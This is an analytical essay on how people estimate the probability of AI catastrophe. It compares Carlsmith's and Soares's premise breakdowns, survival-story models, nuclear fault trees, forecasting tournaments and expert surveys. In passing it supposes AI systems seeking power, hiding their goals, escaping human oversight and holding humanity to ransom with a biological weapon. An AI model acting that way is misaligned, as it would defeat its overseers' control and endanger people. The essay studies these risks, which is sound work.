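In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new credences for the premises. Small increases would have been enough. Raising both 65% credences to 75%, the 80% to 92% and both 40% credences to 46% doubles the product to 10.4%. Few people could say with confidence whether 40% or 46% is the better credence for any of these premises.

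The breakdown is more useful for finding where two people disagree. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares responds to a version of the argument that condenses the six premises into three. Soares is among the most pessimistic people in the field, and later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
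|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such machines by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that people will still want to use | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Dangerous ones take power from humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

The overall estimates differ by a factor of 17, and hardly any of that difference comes from how soon each man expects the machines. Their largest disagreement is over whether people could stop dangerous machines already in use. They would not have known to discuss this if they had compared only their overall estimates of 5% and 77%.

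### Many reasons for doubt

Critics of AI doom can use the same method. The political commentator Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, argues that people who predict doom need to be right about everything, so a single correct objection is enough to prove them wrong. If each of ten objections has only a 20% chance of being correct, he says, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of them is.

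He then lists eight objections of his own, with probabilities that he says he made up. They are that being much more intelligent brings little extra advantage (25%), that getting machines to do what we want will be easy (30%), that machines won't seek power unless someone programs them to (25%), that they will simply be benevolent (10%), that they will find it useful to bargain with us (10%), that they will keep one another in check (10%), that AI research will stagnate indefinitely (35%) and that people are confused about what intelligence is (35%). The probability that all eight are wrong is

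0.75 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.12.

The arithmetic is correct if the objections are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true wouldn't change the probability of the others. They clearly aren't, as Hanania partly admits. He notes that the objection about programming looks like a special case of the objection about getting machines to do what we want, and that the objections about the advantages and the nature of intelligence are close to each other. If we drop the special case and treat the 25% objection about intelligence as part of the 35% one, the probability that all the objections are wrong rises from 12% to 22%.

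Without an assumption about how the objections overlap, the eight numbers only narrow the chance that every objection is wrong to between zero and 65%. It would be 65% if every objection were a special case of the most probable one. It would be zero if they overlapped as little as possible, because at least one would then be certain to be true.

Hanania replies that there are more ways to split objections than to merge them, and that splitting them would make doom look even less likely. But splitting an objection shouldn't by itself change the estimate. Suppose the 30% chance that the machines will be easy to control consists of three separate ways this could happen, each with a 10% chance. Listing all three still gives 30%. The total goes up only if listing them convinces us that 30% was too low.

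He then lowers his figure to 4% by assuming a 40% chance that nothing could prevent the catastrophe and a 40% chance that politics would get in the way of a solution (0.12 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.04). The 4% is the probability that AI would end humanity and that people are able to do something about it. That is useful for deciding whether to work on the problem, but his p(doom) is still 12%, because p(doom) includes catastrophes that people can't prevent.

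A reader's comment below the essay makes the reverse argument that there may be several ways for AI to kill everyone, and any one of them would be enough. Ten independent ways with a 20% chance each would give an 89% chance of doom. Hanania's formula therefore favours whichever side has the longer list.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog was more careful in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is where the p(doom) of 2.6% comes from. Max Harms, who works with both authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the review's five ways to escape doom. Each probability assumes that the escapes before it have failed:

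- Nobody ever builds superintelligent machines that act on their own (10%).
- Ordinary training makes the machines safe enough (70%).
- Researchers find better methods that make them safe (70%).
- The machines do something frightening before they are strong enough to win, and people shut them down (60%).
- The machines turn out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Doom requires all five escapes to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Because these are conditional probabilities, Bentham's Bulldog doesn't need to assume that the escapes are independent. But he does need to have correctly imagined each situation he conditions on, and Harms doubts that he has.

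### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks estimates like this one commit what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. As Harms quotes him, it has three parts. People don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They prefer middling probabilities to ones near 0 or 1, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable. And they forget there may be other ways to reach the same end.

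In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, which alone doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But 50% seems too low for the later stages. If Trump had already survived the scrutiny of the early months and won several states, the usual reasons for expecting him to fail evidently didn't apply, and he would probably survive the remaining stages too.

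The preference for middling numbers affects the estimate even when people correctly account for how the premises depend on each other. Suppose the evidence supported a 90% chance of doom, and someone split doom into six premises. The six conditional probabilities would have to average about 98%, so a cautious person who never went above 90% for any premise would get at most 53%. Soares points out that someone who gives every premise 50% gets about 1.5% from an argument with six premises and 12.5% from one with three, though both arguments describe the same catastrophe.

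Carlsmith anticipated most of this. His report names the same three dangers, and he wrote the three-premise version partly to check that his answer didn't depend on the number of steps. He also restated the argument in terms of humanity being fine, in case people think it more respectable to give low probabilities to alarming claims. His answer stayed at about 5% each time, but this was a weak test because, as he admits, he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises by then.

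Carlsmith's main defence is that multiplying conditional probabilities is valid. Some events require many things to go a certain way, and combining these requirements into one or two big premises can make the events look too probable. In a reply printed with Soares's comments, Carlsmith says that even the simplest case for doom has at least two parts, since someone has to build the machines and then we all have to die as a result. He thinks three premises are few enough that nobody can accuse him of adding steps to get a low number.

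Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar defense, pointing out that psychologists have often found the opposite error, the conjunction fallacy. People judge a detailed story more probable than it is because they forget to multiply the probabilities of its parts. He adds that he estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier ways of avoiding doom had failed, as the chain rule requires.

Harms answers that people can say "given that the earlier stages failed" without taking it into account. His evidence is a remark in the review about taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging each step by a general impression of how such things go and ignoring the details. He shows the problem by applying this method to survival. To live with superintelligent machines for a hundred years, humanity must survive each year in turn. Someone with no particular views about the year 2093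 might think a 99% chance of surviving it sounds reasonable. But if she gives every year the same chance, the probability of surviving all hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which implies a 63% chance of doom. She has forgotten that if people have already lived safely with such machines for decades, the risk in one more year is probably much lower than 1%.

The example shows that the fallacy lowers the estimated probability of whatever the forecaster has split into stages, so it doesn't always lower p(doom).

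Whether Bentham's Bulldog commits it depends on his later numbers. His fourth escape matters only if ordinary training and the best methods researchers could devise have both failed. The problem is then harder than he expected, and perhaps the machines are also better at hiding their goals. Someone could reasonably think that this makes both a frightening but harmless warning and a successful shutdown less likely. Leaving the first two escapes alone and halving the other three, to 35%, 30% and 10%, raises the probability of doom from 2.6% to 11%, and the chain rule doesn't determine whether to halve them.

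Harms also lists routes to catastrophe that the five stages don't cover well. One rogue machine might hold humanity to ransom with a biological weapon even if nearly all the others were safe. Or people might gradually lose power because they can't compete, without any machine attacking them. Bentham's Bulldog gives a separate figure for people misusing AI, but not for these routes.

### Conditions that stand or fall together

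The estimate depends heavily on whether the probabilities are conditional. Suppose doom requires five things, and someone gives each a 50% chance when considering it on its own. If the five are independent, the probability of all of them is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Now suppose that she thinks we live in one of two equally likely worlds. In the hard world, making machines safe is extremely difficult and each of the five things has a 90% chance of happening. In the easy world, each has a 10% chance. Considered on its own, each still has a probability of 50%, which is the average of 90% and 10%. But the probability that all five happen is

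½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 0.295,

or about 30%. This is nearly ten times as high, and not one of the five original numbers has changed.

The chain rule gives the same answer if she uses the right conditional probabilities. Supposing that the first event has happened should make her 90% confident that she is in the hard world, which makes the second event more likely.

| Condition | Probability on its own | Probability if all the earlier ones are true |
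|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |
| All five | 3% if independent | 30% |

A forecaster who wrote 50% in every row would commit the multiple-stage fallacy, but one who worked down the last column would multiply just as many stages without making a mistake.

Soares thinks something ties the conditions together in real estimates too, as the hard world does here. He argues that if the first one or two stages somebody named in advance come to pass, the thinking that led them to name those stages probably got something right, and we should trust it more about the rest. Carlsmith agrees, but replies that the conditions are connected mostly in our beliefs rather than in the world. He sees little reason why the technical difficulty of making machines safe should depend on how soon people build them or on how well governments respond.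 But seeing the first few of Yudkowsky's predictions come true would be a reason to trust his others.

This kind of connection is hard to quantify. A person who assigns 40% to Carlsmith's fifth premise has to imagine a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then guess how much more she would trust the pessimists than she does today.

Ignoring such connections can also distort estimates that combine many people's opinions. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates reports a survey of 42 people interested in the subject, who gave probabilities for an adapted version of Carlsmith's premises. The probabilities assumed that somebody builds artificial general intelligence and set no deadline for the catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of a catastrophe from AI that has escaped human control.

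Bates thinks that averages are misleading here because people's answers vary so much. To capture the variation, Bates made 5,000 artificial forecasts. Each one multiplied a randomly chosen person's answer to the first premise by another randomly chosen answer to the second, and so on. One very low answer makes the product small whatever the other answers are, because no probability can exceed 1. Slightly more than half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, while about one in 20 were 50% or more. Bates's headline result is their geometric mean, 1.6%.

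The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and it is the wrong average for estimating the probability of catastrophe. If we are equally likely to be in a world where the risk is 50% and one where it is 0.05%, the probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 25%. A lottery ticket drawn at random from two with those chances of winning would have the same 25% chance. The geometric mean is 1.6%. Bates concedes that people could argue about whether 1.6% gives the fair betting odds, and that the ordinary average is much higher.

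Mixing different people's answers can also distort the estimate. Suppose a survey has two respondents, a pessimist who gives each of five premises 90% and an optimist who gives each 10%. Their estimates of doom are 59% and 0.001%, which average 30%. If we build artificial forecasts by picking each answer at random from either person, the average drops to 3%, because most of the forecasts combine answers from both. These are the same numbers as in the hard and easy worlds. When Bates asked the real respondents directly for an overall probability, they gave 23.2% on average, somewhat more than the 18.7% from multiplying, as one would expect if people who worry about one premise tend to worry about the others.

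Bates is more convincing in arguing that a single average hides important uncertainty about the risk. If the risk is probably very low but possibly enormous, finding out which would be very valuable, and Bates suggests focusing most on whether people could contain a misbehaving machine.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end. Arguments for doom make people look for the weakest step, and any story about the future has weak steps. These three philosophers ask instead how humanity could survive, and examine four answers:

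- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy humanity.

They compare the stories to slices of Swiss cheese. Each story is a layer of protection with holes in it, and humanity is destroyed only if the holes line up. The probability of destruction is the probability that the first layer fails, multiplied by the probability that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. The philosophers calculate this for several imaginary people. The rows below give each person's probability that a story succeeds if the ones above it have failed.

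| Survival story | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does. Over four layers the difference grows to 9⁴, so his probability of doom is 6,561 times as high as hers. A person can also be vague and give each story between 5% and 25%. The probability of doom is then between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, which is what five layers would produce.)

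Cappelen and colleagues think some of the columns are more sensible than others. They argue that every story faces serious difficulties, such as each country's incentive to keep going while others hold back, so nobody should be as confident as the strong optimist. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves us. To keep her probability of doom below 5%, she has to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if neither plateau did. The philosophers conclude that the risk is significant, perhaps at least 5%.

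The method makes it harder for a sceptic to assume survival without argument. But its results depend on the number of survival stories, just as Carlsmith's depend on the number of premises. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a 6.25% chance of doom from four survival stories and 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises. Adding a fifth story at 50% would lower the 6.25% to 3.1%.

The philosopher Leonard Dung has suggested such a fifth way. There might be many superhuman machines, most of them hostile to human interests, with none able to take over because the others would stop it. This may be why no human has ever destroyed humanity. No individual is strong enough, and large groups find it hard to cooperate on killing everyone else.

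Dung concludes more generally that people who estimate the probability of doom by listing ways to survive will probably overlook some and overestimate it, while people who list ways to be destroyed will probably overlook some and underestimate it. Survival stories therefore provide an upper bound on the probability of doom, and arguments like Carlsmith's provide a lower bound. Dung recommends using both. If a person's lower bound is above her upper bound, she knows that at least one of her estimates is wrong.

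Adding a final story called "humanity survives in some other way" would make the list complete, but Dung thinks this wouldn't help. Nobody can estimate the probability of a collection of futures without any idea of what is in it.

In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. Suppose you predict whether a friend will come to your party by estimating the chances that he will be ill, lose his babysitter or get a better invitation. He might stay away for some other reason, but this would be surprising, because you know why people miss parties. The philosophers think their stories similarly cover most of the plausible ways humanity could survive.

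The comparison makes their list look better founded than it is. People know why guests fail to turn up because they have seen it happen many times, but no one has seen what happens to a civilisation when superintelligent machines arrive.

Dung's method also requires a stronger condition than he states, because a survival story can help set an upper bound only if it guarantees survival. A story can easily fall short of that. In Harms's example, a rogue machine with a biological weapon could kill everyone in a world where ordinary training had made nearly all machines safe. Both the upper and lower bounds are also only as good as the credences that go into them. The moderate optimist's upper bound is 6.25%, while Soares's three premises give a lower bound of 77%. Neither is being inconsistent, so although the bounds can expose a contradiction in one person's beliefs, they can't settle an argument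 between two people.

Carlsmith's 5% and a survival-story figure can't be the low and high ends of one range, because they estimate different risks. His estimate is for catastrophe from power-seeking machines before 2070, while the survival stories cover a few thousand years and include destruction by terrorists who use AI.

### Reactors and their parts

Multiplying the probabilities of conditions can give a more trustworthy estimate when somebody has measured the inputs. Nuclear engineers do this with fault trees. They start with an accident, such as a reactor core melting, and work backwards through the failures that could cause it until they reach parts like pumps and valves. They multiply the probabilities when several failures must happen together, and add them (roughly, if the probabilities are small) when any one failure would be enough. A fault tree can therefore include many routes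 to the same accident, unlike a single list of premises such as Carlsmith's.

Suppose a reactor loses its cooling if both of its pumps fail or if its power supply fails. Each pump fails 1 time in 100, and the power supply fails 1 time in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, and the reactor loses its cooling 1 time in 5,000. But suppose one pump failure in ten has a cause, such as a flood, that also disables the other pump. Both pumps then fail about 1 time in 900. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it has the same effect as the hard world in the earlier example.

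In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which applied these methods to two American power stations. The study used records of how often pumps, valves and diesel generators had failed in nuclear plants and other industries, but relied more on judgement for operators' mistakes. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. A 1978 review for the Commission found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. In March 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

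By the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 14,500 years. Five cores had melted or been destroyed: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 2,900 reactor-years, or seven times the rate in the study.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that the study didn't cover. The United States has had one such accident in roughly 4,000 reactor-years. If the study's rate was right, the chance of at least one in that time was about 18%, so the American record doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. The three meltdowns at Fukushima were a common-cause failure, since a single tsunami flooded the backup generators that should have kept the reactors cool.

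So engineers with measured failure rates for most of the parts produced an estimate that may have been several times too low, and later accidents made it possible to check. The AI estimates have neither advantage. There is no record of how often civilisations find it much harder to build safe superintelligent machines than dangerous ones, so Carlsmith's 40% for that premise is a judgement, as is the 95% that Soares gives to a similar one. The chain rule is objective, because anyone who accepts Carlsmith's six credences has to accept his 5%, but the credences themselves are subjective.

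## Can experts and skilled forecasters supply the number?

Carlsmith and Soares put numbers on the same argument and got about 5% and 77%. Someone with no view of her own might prefer to ask a large group of experts, or people whose past predictions have been good. A good enough record could justify trusting a forecaster's p(doom) even if she couldn't explain it, just as patients can trust a doctor whose diagnoses are usually right without following her reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no record could justify such trust in forecasts of extinction.

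### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most elaborate attempt to collect such judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. The other half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. Most of them had earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting competition (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

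According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good predictions that both groups could accept. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and the two groups later exchanged arguments. Participants wrote out their reasons and could win money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

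Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

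The lower half of the table is about extinction, so it leaves out any future in which machines permanently rule over billions of living people. Someone could agree with the 0.38% figure and still have a much higher p(doom).

Answers also varied widely around the median within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more, while the lowest quarter gave answers too close to zero to see on the institute's graph. The experts' 3% is the median of only 29 answers.

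One might suspect that the groups disagreed mainly about how soon powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, exists by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had earlier given a median of 0.225% for extinction by AI by 2100, and on this assumption they gave 1% for extinction. The experts went from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times afterwards, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen once such machines existed. (The later question didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction, so the comparison is rough.)

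Superforecasters thought the risk was worth addressing even though they put its probability below 1%. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that the two groups did not change each other's views much in four months of discussion. The researchers think this would be puzzling if participants had carefully weighed evidence about the distant future, but less so if they mostly looked for support for what they already believed, since nobody would embarrass them by checking a forecast for 2100. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

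Some of the failure may have had more mundane causes. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast, waiting more than a week for feedback, and then struggling to read other people's hasty notes. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A later study by the institute brought together 22 people from the two camps to find out why they disagreed. The institute reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

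### How to score a forecast

To decide which group deserves more trust, we need to measure accuracy. Suppose a forecaster says there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow. One day's weather can't show whether she was right, but a scoring rule gives each forecast a score, and her average over many days reflects her skill.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry, and a lower score is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. This is ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 if it rains and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 if it doesn't, and a score closer to zero is better.

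Both rules reward honesty. If the true probability of rain is q and she reports p, her expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

She can't change the first term, which comes from the unpredictability of the weather. The second term is zero only if she reports q, so she can't improve her expected score by exaggerating in either direction.

The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules treat small probabilities differently. If a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens, her Brier score for that question is 1, but her logarithmic score is minus infinity, and no later success can raise her average. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this gives forecasters an incentive to inflate their estimates of extinction. They say that someone with only a vague range in mind does best to report the higher end.

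This isn't quite right. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. Under either rule, her best report is the average, about 5%. That isn't inflated, even though it is far above 0.01%, because it is the credence her beliefs imply. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the rules reward reporting the average, though they suggest the median might better represent what she believes.

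Neither rule can score a forecast for 2100 until 2100, and nobody would be alive to be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. The idea is that if everyone works hard to find the truth, the best way to predict others' answers is to work out the right answer yourself. In earlier tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

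In both groups, participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts. If people with this skill also predict the future more accurately, the true risk is probably lower than either group's overall median.

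Hadshar also discusses a less flattering explanation. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may just have known what their friends thought. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people.

Reciprocal scoring also works less well when there is little evidence to find. If more effort doesn't bring a forecaster closer to the truth, she may score better by guessing what people usually say. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the institute has now published its medians, so participants in a future tournament could start from 3% and 0.38% and make small adjustments. Their answers might then agree more closely even if no one had learned anything new about AI.

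### The first forecasts to come due

The participants also answered short-run questions, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave the actual outcome.

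| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but this treats the questions as independent. Anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong, so the results are closer to one mistake than to four.

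Over all 38 questions, the experts and the skilled forecasters were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that everything would stay the same or that current trends would continue.

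Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that if we trust either group, it should be the superforecasters, because earlier research had found that trained forecasters predict better than subject experts. The tournament's results no longer support this preference, at least for AI.

It's harder to say how much the superforecasters should raise their estimates of extinction. If their only mistake was to underestimate the speed of progress, they should go no higher than about 1%, the median they gave when they assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070. But forecasters who underestimated how capable machines would become may also have been wrong about what those machines would do.

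The institute also checked whether people who did well on the short-run questions were more or less worried about the long run, and found no significant correlation for any of the risks. The first 38 answers therefore give little basis for choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

### Can a record expose someone who exaggerates small risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that even a very long record would not settle the matter. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows each true probability and reports it. G knows them too, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million.

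F is defined as the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each need to answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of a better average score than G. They conclude that detecting someone who systematically overestimates small risks is impossible in practice.

Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01. Only a fraction ε of the questions have true probabilities low enough for the minimum to matter. On those questions, F's average advantage is roughly ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, it is about ε² (0.0001) under the logarithmic score and ε³ (0.000001) under the Brier score. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than this, with a variance of about 0.1. Averaging over N questions reduces the typical error due to luck to √(0.1/N),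 which has to be smaller than F's advantage. That takes about 1/ε⁴ questions (a hundred million) under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score.

The numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions. G might look better just because her events happened to turn out as expected. If both answer the same questions, as people in a tournament do, most of this luck cancels out. When both say 60%, they get the same score whatever happens, so their scores can differ only on the questions where G raises her answer to 1%.

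Narayanan and Kapoor don't do the calculation for shared questions, but it isn't difficult. Under the logarithmic score, F's expected advantage per question is about ε²/4, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. For a 95% chance of being ahead, F's expected lead has to be 1.645 times the standard deviation of that lead, which gives

N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) ÷ (ε²/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε²,

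or about 110,000 questions. Under the Brier score, the expected advantage is about ε³/3 and the variance ε⁴/3, so N is about 8.1/ε², or 80,000.

Someone who wanted to catch G would also skip questions about coin tosses. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, the number of questions needed falls by another factor of 100.

| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
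|---|---|---|
| F and G answer different ones | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| F and G answer the same ones | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| They answer the same ones, all about events below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

A thousand questions is still a lot, but feasible. Bigger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. Suppose G gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that each really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so we would have good reason to think her estimates were too high.

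The same reasoning applies to the tournament's two medians, 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. The chance that none of 100 independent events happens is 5% if each has a 3% chance and 68% if each has a 0.38% chance. A hundred trials would therefore often be enough to tell the two medians apart. Both probabilities are large enough to measure this way, but we can't observe a hundred Earths where people are about to build superintelligent machines.

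We could test forecasters on other rare events instead, such as dam collapses, bank failures and coups, to find out who exaggerates their probabilities, but skill at predicting those events may not carry over to AI. This is another of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections, and the arithmetic doesn't address it. Suppose someone with a superb record of predicting elections announces, without giving any evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We wouldn't believe her, because being good at predicting elections doesn't make anyone good at predicting alien landings. Similarly, a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on a thousand questions about dam collapses and still be wrong about AI by a factor of 100, in either direction.

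How far forecasting skill transfers is partly an empirical question. Superforecasters have transferred their skill from one country's politics to another's, mostly in forecasts of a year or two. The tournament tested whether it also transfers to forecasts of AI benchmarks about three years ahead, and the results were poor. No one has yet tested whether it transfers to unprecedented events decades away. Some of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and the results may at least show whether people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over eight.

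A record of this kind is more useful for questions that resemble the ones it is based on. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has correctly predicted several milestones in AI will probably do well on the next one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which Narayanan co-authored, collects such forecasts.

### Who gets asked, and who answers

A larger survey might show what experts as a whole believe, though it doesn't remove these difficulties. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In one question, quoted in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".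 The median for "extremely bad" was 5%.

The 5% is not comparable with the tournament's 3%, because the question gave no date, assumed that someone builds the machines, and allowed respondents to count outcomes other than extinction as extremely bad. Wording also affected answers within the survey. Some respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance that an inability to control advanced AI causes it, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. The group's answers were therefore inconsistent, though perhaps no individual's were, since different people answered the two questions.

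About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey, and half of those respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. Among everyone contacted, the share with that view could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the people who didn't reply hold it, to 92.5%, if they all do. The true share is surely somewhere in between, but the size of the survey doesn't show where.

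The Forecasting Research Institute is now trying to do better with LEAP, a panel of individually chosen experts. Murphy and colleagues say its 339 members include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists answers from 277 experts to the survey of August and September 2025, or about four-fifths of the panel. That is much higher than 15%, but it only counts people who had already agreed to join.

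In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

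| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are conditional probabilities, so to combine them we need the probability of each scenario. In 2025 the average expert gave 28% to slow progress, 23% to rapid progress and 49% to something in between. If the risk in the middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk of such a catastrophe by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%.

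This calculation is rough because it combines averages from one year with medians from another. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* noticed a separate problem with the scenario figures. The institute asked its experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match to reality. An expert who was certain that 30% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario should answer 30%, even if she was certain that most would choose a different one.

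The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 12% for the same kind of catastrophe by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. The panel gave a lower median even when assuming rapid progress, and after four years in which AI had advanced faster than most forecasters expected. Perhaps experts have become less worried about a given level of AI, but the two groups are also made up of different people, and the panel includes many economists and policy researchers.

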